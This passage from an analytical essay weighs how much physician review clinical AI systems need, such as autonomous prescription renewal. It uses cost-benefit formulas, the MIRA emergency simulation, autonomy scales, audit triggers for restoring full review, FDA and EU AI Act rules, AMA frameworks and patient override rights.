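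The essay gives little weight to a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, since the models have improved greatly, but epocrates notes that newer models have also replaced those behind the essay's favourable results, including GPT-4. It isn't clear whether today's physicians would lower the performance of today's best models by as much or more. The authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians, and concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases.

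Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that doing better on measurable tasks often fails to improve patients' health. In the Kenyan randomised trial he cites, the AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. This is a strong objection to claims about "better care". But the trial tested AI advice to clinicians, who often followed it only partly, so Emanuel and his co-authors could answer that the clinicians reduced its benefit. Only a trial that included a group treated by AI alone could settle this.

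John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He is right that a physician's job includes more than the five tasks, but a company that wants to automate only renewals does not need its AI to do the whole job.

Clinicians could also review some cases and not others. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose assigning each case to the AI alone, a clinician alone, or both. The assignment would depend on the AI's confidence, the seriousness of the decision, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and clinicians. They cite a radiology system in which dividing the work raised sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with radiologists working unaided. An AI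 that is better than its reviewers on average could therefore still be the wrong choice for some identifiable patients.

### What 574 simulated emergencies can show

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) reports one of the most complete tests of an AI working alone. The system, called MIRA, handled 574 emergency cases from a Boston hospital's records. A second AI played each patient and answered questions from the history in that patient's file. MIRA could order tests, receive the real results, make a diagnosis, prescribe drugs, schedule surgery and admit the patient, all inside a simulated health record.

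MIRA's diagnosis matched the recorded one in 88.9% of cases, ranging from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis. Physicians worked through 311 of the cases under the same conditions. MIRA was right in 87.8% of these, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of six, mostly residents. MIRA was still wrong in about one case in eight. No physicians worked with MIRA, so the study can't show whether their corrections would have helped.

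A physician also checked MIRA's orders for 56 patients and found no serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts or unsafe opioid prescriptions. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 56 patients is compatible with a true rate of about 5% for any one of these problems. The dose was wrong in 11 of 468 prescriptions, or 2.4%. Patients had more than eight prescriptions each on average, so those errors could have affected as many as 11 of the 56 patients, or about one in five.

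A simulation is a good way to compare an AI with physicians, because both can have identical information and no patient is at risk. But the simulated patients were easier to interview than real ones, because their answers came from discharge summaries, in which a clinician had already organized the patient's account. Every patient had one of eight diagnoses, and the researchers selected cases in which the emergency department's diagnosis agreed with the final one. The simulation used only the first result of each test, so it could not show whether MIRA would detect that a treatment was failing.

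The retinopathy device shows how much such differences can matter. It had a sensitivity of 87% in the clinics, while a nearly identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. The laboratory's reference standard used the same images as the AI, and the clinics' newly trained staff took poorer photographs than professionals would have. MIRA might lose accuracy in the same way, though a newer version might do better, as The Decoder notes that MIRA's underlying models are already outdated. Ferber and colleagues expect early use to involve narrower tasks under physician review.

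Tests on real records avoid some of these problems. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported that an OpenAI model had outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Adam Rodman, a Harvard physician, told Narang (2026) that simply deploying an accurate model does not mean it will make a difference to patient care.

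### Who answers for the decision

Rodman and Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they argue that clinicians should remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They write that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, often with no single correct answer. Guidelines come from trials whose participants may differ from the patient in health, circumstances or goals, so a good clinician will sometimes depart from the guideline, and someone has to be accountable for that choice.

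No error rate could fully answer this argument, partly because some of these decisions can't be scored as right or wrong. If the woman renewing lisinopril in the earlier example has a dangerously high potassium level, a blood test can show that the renewal was unsafe. But suppose her potassium is normal and the drug makes her slightly dizzy. She might prefer the dizziness to a higher risk of stroke, or she might not. Even if most physicians on a panel would make one choice, the other would not be an error.

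Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs options differently from a system "with nothing to lose". If so, the difference should affect patients, and a trial could look for it. If people treated by an AI met their own goals as often as people treated by accountable clinicians, and trusted their care as much, this reason for keeping clinicians in charge would be much weaker.

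The question of responsibility would remain even if the AI made no errors, because a sound decision can still end badly. A patient who bleeds on a correctly prescribed blood thinner may want to know who decided that the risk was worth taking. Someone other than the treating clinician could be responsible. For example, IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the device, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". That could compensate a patient for a missed diagnosis, but it would not give the patient a clinician's explanation of a choice. The device also leaves the treatment decision to an eye specialist, so it is compatible with what Parsons and Rodman want.

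Their argument is also a criticism of careless supervision. They say a clinician really owns a decision only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A physician who approves renewals without reading them does not meet this condition, and neither does one whose name appears on a Utah prescription that the AI issued alone.

Requiring an accountable clinician for every decision also disadvantages people who can't get an appointment. Someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets may be safer with a renewal from an AI than with no renewal. Parsons and Rodman give good reasons for wanting a clinician to be accountable for each decision, but they are much less persuasive when no clinician is available to make it.

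## Setting the amount of human review from the errors that remain

A hospital or regulator can decide how much review an AI needs by comparing the harm review prevents with the time and money it takes. Even very rare errors may justify checking every case if each one is dangerous enough, while frequent but trivial mistakes may justify only a light check.

### When reviewing every case is worth the cost

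Let *e* be the AI error rate and *d* the detection rate, as before, and let *H* now be the average harm, in dollars, of an error that reaches a patient. Reviewing one case then prevents *e*·*d*·*H* of harm on average. Case-by-case review is worth its cost when:

*e*·*d*·*H* > *k* + (1 − *e*)·*f*·*G*

Here *k* is the cost of one review, *f* is the false correction rate and *G* is the average harm of a false correction. In these invented examples, reviewers catch half of the errors and never change a sound recommendation. Each review costs $15, or five minutes of a physician's time at $180 an hour:

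| AI error rate | Average harm of an error | Harm prevented per case | Worth $15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2,000 | $30 | Yes |
| 0.5% | $2,000 | $5 | No |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $125 | Yes |

Checking a sample may be enough for the case in the second row. The third row could describe a blood thinner, for which reviewing every output is worthwhile even though the AI is right 99.5% of the time.

False corrections can make reviewing every case worse than reviewing a sample. In the first row, if reviewers change 1% of sound recommendations and each change does $200 of harm, the cost of review rises by only about $2 per case. If they change 3% and each change does $1,000 of harm, it rises by about $29. Review then costs $44 per case to prevent $30 of harm, and patients would be better off if only a sample were reviewed.

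The product *e*·*d* is the share of recommendations that clinicians rightly correct. A company can measure this share without knowing *e* and *d* separately, by having independent clinicians judge the corrections. If the share is low because reviewers miss most of the errors, the better response may be to improve the review.

The next table compares four options for an AI that errs in 3% of cases, at $2,000 per error:

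| Form of review | Cost per case | Errors caught | Harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $60 | $60 |
| Quick glance | $3 | 10% | $54 | $57 |
| Ordinary review | $15 | 50% | $30 | $45 |
| Careful review | $25 | 80% | $12 | $37 |

The quick glance prevents $6 of harm for $3, but it leaves nine tenths of the errors uncorrected. Careful review costs the most per case, but it has the lowest total cost once the harm from remaining errors is included. A hospital should therefore compare every form of review it could realistically offer, not just check whether its current one pays for itself.

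### Matching the review to the risk

The rule works best when a hospital applies it to each group of drugs separately. Suppose a service handles 1,000 renewals with an error rate of 0.5%, and reviewers catch half of the errors. An error does $50,000 of harm if it involves one of the 100 renewals for blood thinners, and $2,000 if it involves one of the other 900. Reviewing all the renewals costs $15,000 and prevents $17,000 of harm, a gain of $2,000. Reviewing only the blood thinners costs $1,500 and prevents $12,500 of harm, a gain of $11,000.

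*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a review of AI for kidney care, recommends this kind of division, with approval thresholds for each task based on how an error would affect the patient. For example, an AI might look for missing blood tests by itself but need a clinician's approval for riskier steps.

Retrospective review costs about as much as case-by-case review and doesn't make patients wait, but it prevents only the harm that has not yet happened when the physician reads the file. In the first example, case-by-case review prevents $30 of harm for $15. If waiting for approval causes an average of $10 of harm through missed doses, the net gain is $5. If 80% of the harm is still preventable the next day, retrospective review prevents $24 of harm for $15, a net gain of $9, and is the better choice. If only 40% is preventable, as might be true of a drug that can cause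 sudden bleeding, retrospective review has a net loss of $3.

Sampled review directly helps few of the patients whose cases physicians read, and none of the others. Its main value is in finding faults that the company can fix. At an error rate of 0.5% and $2,000 per error, the AI's errors cause an average of $10 of harm per case. Reviewing 5% of cases at $15 each costs an average of 75 cents per case, so sampling pays for itself if the resulting fixes reduce the error rate from 0.5% to about 0.46% or lower. That is a small reduction, but it requires somebody to act on the findings.

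### What the rule leaves out

An average error rate can hide differences between groups of patients. Suppose an AI makes five errors in 1,000 renewals, three among 900 patients who speak English well and two among 100 who don't. If each error does $2,000 of harm and reviewers catch half of the errors, review prevents about $3 of harm per case in the first group and $20 in the second. A company that used the overall figure of $5 would drop review for both. Even if review cost more than it saved in both groups, the second would still have six times the error rate of the first, and many people would consider that unfair. Basing *H* partly on lost wages can also be unfair, because an error that harms a retired person then counts for less.

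The rule also leaves out consent and accountability. Some patients would rather have a physician read their renewal, even if the expected benefit is only $5, and the formula doesn't include that preference. It also counts a $2,000 injury as the same loss whether or not anyone is held responsible for it. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association published its views in October on which parties should be responsible when clinical AI fails. A hospital needs to settle who is responsible before it moves to lighter review.

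Finally, the rule treats *e*, *d* and *H* as known. Suppose physicians review 250 blood thinner renewals and make no serious corrections. By the rule of three, the long-run rate at which they rightly correct serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. At $50,000 per error, review could be preventing between $0 and $600 of harm per case. The upper limit would not fall to $15, the cost of a review, until physicians had reviewed about 10,000 cases without a serious correction. For a dangerous drug, a short pilot with no serious corrections therefore can't show that review costs more than the harm it prevents.

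### Five levels of clinical autonomy

The autonomy scale that Liu and Liu published in November 2026 is a way to describe what a company or hospital has allowed an AI to do. They classify each task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can be at several levels at once. The examples here are invented:

| Level | Name | Example for a patient taking lisinopril |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays her latest potassium result |
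| A1 | Advisory decision support | It advises a renewal, and the physician writes the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the prescription and sends it once the physician approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It renews the prescription itself, within fixed limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It adjusts her treatment over several months as her blood pressure changes |

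At A2 on the scale, the AI begins to prepare actions that the computer system can carry out, but a person must approve each one before release. At A3, it begins to act without that approval. Utah's first phase is therefore at A2, and its two later phases are at A3.

Liu and Liu require the approval at A2 to be explicit, specific to the case and informed. By that standard, a physician who approves fifty renewals without opening the files has not authorised any of them. The service would nominally be at A2, but patients would have about as much protection as at A3.

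The scale is less useful for choosing between retrospective and sampled review because it puts both at A3, although a physician reads every file within days in retrospective review and nobody reads most of the files in sampled review. Liu and Liu leave this kind of detail to two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the AI may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital records which procedures a surgeon may perform. An "autonomy safety case" is an argument that the evidence from a particular deployment justifies the AI's authority there, with an account of the remaining risks.

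A safety case for lisinopril renewals might be built on the claim that the AI makes a dangerous error in fewer than one in 1,000 of the clinic's own patients. It would include an independent audit to support the claim, an explanation of how a pharmacist or a later blood test could catch the remaining errors, and the conditions under which the claim would stop being true. A correction rate could be part of the evidence, but it couldn't replace the audit.

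Evidence from deployments is scarce. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, in which only 5% used real patient data and nearly half used questions in the style of medical exams. A company that wants a convincing safety case will usually have to collect its own deployment data.

*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* extends the idea to AI that manages a patient over time. It points out that a change in the patient's condition can make an AI unsuitable for autonomous use even if its software stays the same. A patient who was stable on lisinopril in March may have failing kidneys by September. The proposed safety case therefore covers when the AI must give up some of its authority, which reviewers are responsible and how quickly they must respond. The paper also calls for a record of unfinished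 tasks, such as an overdue blood test, that survives software updates and hand-offs.

A companion essay, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), argues that good performance is necessary but that an AI's authority should also depend on whether people can recover from its failures. Recovery requires that someone would notice the failure, could interrupt it, and could reverse or treat the damage, and that the damage would stay within limits. The essay is about machines that physically handle patients, but these four conditions suit prescriptions too. A wrongly renewed cholesterol tablet meets all four fairly well, but a wrongly renewed blood thinner meets them poorly because the first sign of trouble may be a serious bleed.

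This test supplements the cost rule, which would accept a rare catastrophe if its average cost were low enough. However, both proposals are conceptual, and Liu and Liu say that researchers still need to test them. They also say that increasing an AI's autonomy is optional, so a hospital can keep a good AI at A1 or A2 indefinitely.

### Moving to lighter review, and back

A company should need different evidence for each step, because each step removes a different protection:

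| Step | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|
| From case-by-case to retrospective review | An independent audit that includes accepted renewals puts the error rate below a limit set in advance for each drug group. Most of the harm from the remaining errors is still preventable when a physician reads the file. |
| From retrospective to sampled review | Reading every file prevents less harm than it costs, even at the top of the confidence interval. Measured results show what pharmacists and other checks catch. The sample is large enough to reveal a deterioration quickly. |

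In both steps, the evidence should come from the version of the software that will run afterwards, and the auditors should not work for the company. A hospital could reduce physician review for vitamin D and cholesterol drugs while physicians continue to approve every blood thinner.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes a similar process. A hospital breaks the work into tasks and gives each a starting level of review based on its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can check the result, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the patient. The hospital then considers raising the level if an error would be severe or irreversible, if the evidence conflicts, or if the task could affect some groups unfairly. Physicians keep the high-stakes tasks whose results are hard to check. The process does not take into account how often clinicians have corrected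 the AI.

A company that audits a larger sample learns sooner that its AI has become worse. Suppose a service issues 2,000 renewals a month with an error rate of 0.5%, and an update raises the rate to 2%. Auditors read 5% of the renewals, or 100 a month, and recognise every error they see. The company has agreed to bring back full review if they find three or more errors in a month. At the old error rate, they would find that many by chance about once in six years. At the new rate, the chance is about one in three each month, so the company would take about three months on average to bring back full review. In that time the AI would make about 120 errors instead of 30.

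With a sample of 400 files a month and an alarm at six errors, the false alarm rate would be similar, but the company would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change in the first month. The larger sample costs an extra $4,500 a month, while the update causes 30 extra errors a month, or $60,000 of harm at $2,000 each. Reading many more files for a month or two after each update would therefore be sensible, and the company could reduce the sample again if the error rate has not risen.

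Not every problem calls for the same response. Liu and Liu distinguish between withholding a single action, reducing the AI's authority and suspending it. Applied to renewals, with invented triggers, this might mean:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy network is down, so the AI can't check the current dose | Withhold the renewal and send the request to a physician |
| Audited errors for blood thinners exceed the agreed limit | Physicians approve every blood thinner renewal again |
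| One group of patients has a much higher error rate | Physicians approve renewals for that group until the company finds the cause |
| The company adds drugs or changes the model | Physicians approve renewals of new drugs, and auditors read a larger sample of the rest |
| Several patients are in hospital after the same mistake | Suspend the service |

Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, recommend monitoring how often clinicians override the AI, along with unusual patterns of action, declining performance and differences between patient groups. A rise or fall in corrections is a reason to investigate, and planting errors for reviewers to catch can show whether a fall means they have become less careful.

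Returning to full review also requires enough reviewers. At five minutes each, 2,000 renewals take about 167 hours a month, or roughly one physician working full time. A company that dismissed its reviewers when it moved to sampling might find it hard to return to full review, and would have a strong reason to explain away a bad audit. It could agree in advance to stop issuing renewals by AI whenever it can't provide the required review.

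### What US and EU rules require

Congress created the US exemption for some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA issued guidance on the exemption on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with a revised version on January 29, according to Chen (2026) of MedDeviceGuide. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarises the exemption's four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information. Its recommendations must be for health professionals, who must be able to review the basis for them independently.

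None of the four criteria is a measured error rate or correction rate. Software with a 10% correction rate could meet them while software with a 1% rate fails, depending on what the software does and what the clinician can examine. According to the training organisation CITI Program, the guidance calls for developers to give clinicians the results of clinical validation and the software's known limitations. This information helps clinicians decide how far to trust a recommendation, but no validation result allows them to stop reviewing.

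FDA considered automation bias. According to the National Law Review, the agency will take into account how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it decides whether a professional can independently review a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency did not define which decisions are "time critical". A renewal is rarely as urgent as a suspected stroke, but a physician with two hundred requests to clear in a morning has little more time to think about each one.

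Software that makes recommendations directly to patients does not qualify for the exemption. An AI that issues renewals without a physician also appears not to qualify, because no professional reviews the basis for each decision. FDA could then assess it as a device, as it did the retinopathy test, whose trial had accuracy targets. The agency has linked autonomy to measured performance for individual products, but it has no general rule for how accurate a product must be to operate with a given level of autonomy.

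Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. The article does not require a physician to confirm each medical decision.

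A separate article of the Act also requires developers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but the Act doesn't set a level of accuracy that would justify less oversight. As passed in 2024, it would apply these requirements from August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need outside certification. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028. Neither date has arrived, so makers of these devices don't yet have to comply with the human oversight article.

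*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* concludes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should change as AI becomes more autonomous, or how much review is still meaningful. In the US, some of these decisions now fall to hospitals. Handler writes that FDA's looser oversight shifts more responsibility for safety to developers and health systems. They can use the cost rule or the safety case to make these decisions, but neither is mandatory.

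### The American Medical Association's framework

In August 2026, the AMA, in partnership with the Digital Medicine Society, published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework for physicians' work with AI. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that, as things stand, "physicians have to be in the loop". The framework is more flexible. In it, the AMA writes that the "objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today." It expects physicians to help decide which work they should lead, which they can safely hand to other staff, patients or technology, and "where human oversight remains essential".

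This leaves room for unsupervised use of AI in some tasks, but the AMA gives no error rate or other test for choosing them. It lists five lasting responsibilities for physicians: human connection, clinical judgment, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology and advancing the profession. A committee deciding on blood pressure renewals would find general principles there but no way to tell whether a 3% correction rate was good enough.

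The AMA came closer to setting a test in October, when it released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its principle is that these agents need supporting evidence and must maintain high-quality performance (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. Requiring agents to maintain their performance is useful because it implies that an agent could lose its permission if its results got worse.

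Some of the association's members wanted closer review. Their resolution, which the AMA (2026) received in April, called for regular meetings, for example weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations. The reviewers would also look for delayed consequences that a physician could not have seen when approving a renewal, such as kidney damage three months later. Reviewing every patient would be very expensive for a busy service, and reviewing a random sample plus every patient who went to hospital would probably find most of the same problems.

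### Can a busy clinician be the safety system?

In the *BMJ* essay *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that clinician approval shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and is not a reliable failsafe. They call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians already short of time and attention can care for patients and also catch the errors of complex AI systems.

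In one example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the AI turns out to be right.

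Rejecting the AI's advice therefore takes more work and carries more personal risk than accepting it, so a low correction rate partly reflects that extra work and risk. A hospital could reduce both by making corrections quick to record and by protecting clinicians who reject an AI's advice for good reasons.

The evidence on missed errors strongly supports this criticism, since reviewers in several studies caught fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. This doesn't mean hospitals should drop the review, because a physician who catches 40% of dangerous errors may still be worth $15 a case, even though she is a poor safety system. The criticism applies most strongly to developers who use her review as a reason not to fix the AI, or who treat her signature as proof that the output was safe.

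Those who want to end case-by-case review can use the same argument, since less is lost by dropping a weak check, but even a weak check stops some errors. If clinicians are poor at checking, the AI needs a lower error rate before it can be used, with or without them. Developers would have to show this by testing the AI by itself, and hospitals could have clinicians focus on fewer cases that are doubtful or dangerous, as Jia and colleagues propose.

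### Keeping a human override

An override lets a patient or clinician stop or reverse an AI's decision. Unlike review, it doesn't require anyone to read the cases that no one questions. Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that every autonomous diagnostic system in sub-Saharan Africa should have an override built in.

One of Brown and Yamoah's cases is software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays in Tanzania. Its main selling point is that it can work where no trained person is available to read the image. They report that patients are not told that an AI has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human to check it. A patient whose tuberculosis the software misses may go home untreated and infect other people. Validation studies in Zambia found that similar tools performed well, but did not address whether patients knew about the AI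 or could challenge its result.

Brown and Yamoah base their argument on consent. They consider it a medical act when an AI analyses a patient's data and produces a clinical result, so the patient has the usual rights to know about it, refuse it or ask for a human review. A lower error rate would not remove those rights, just as a surgeon's excellent record does not remove the need for consent to operate.

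There are also practical reasons to have an override, however well the AI has performed in the past. The patient may know something that the AI never asked about, or an update may introduce a new fault. A pharmacist who sees five strange prescriptions in one morning needs a way to stop the sixth, even if the system was right in the previous 10,000 cases.

An override costs much less than full review. If one patient in a hundred asks for a physician and each request costs $15, the average cost is 15 cents per patient. Even if each of those physicians replaced a good decision with a bad one, the overall error rate would rise by at most one percentage point. People who think human correction makes good AI worse therefore have much less reason to object to an override than to routine review.

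Finding someone to answer the request is harder. In a clinic with no radiologist, a right to human review may mean a wait of several weeks, and a rule that banned screening until a radiologist was available could leave more tuberculosis undetected. The clinic could still tell patients that an AI read the X-ray and offer a sputum test to anyone who doubts the result or still has a cough.
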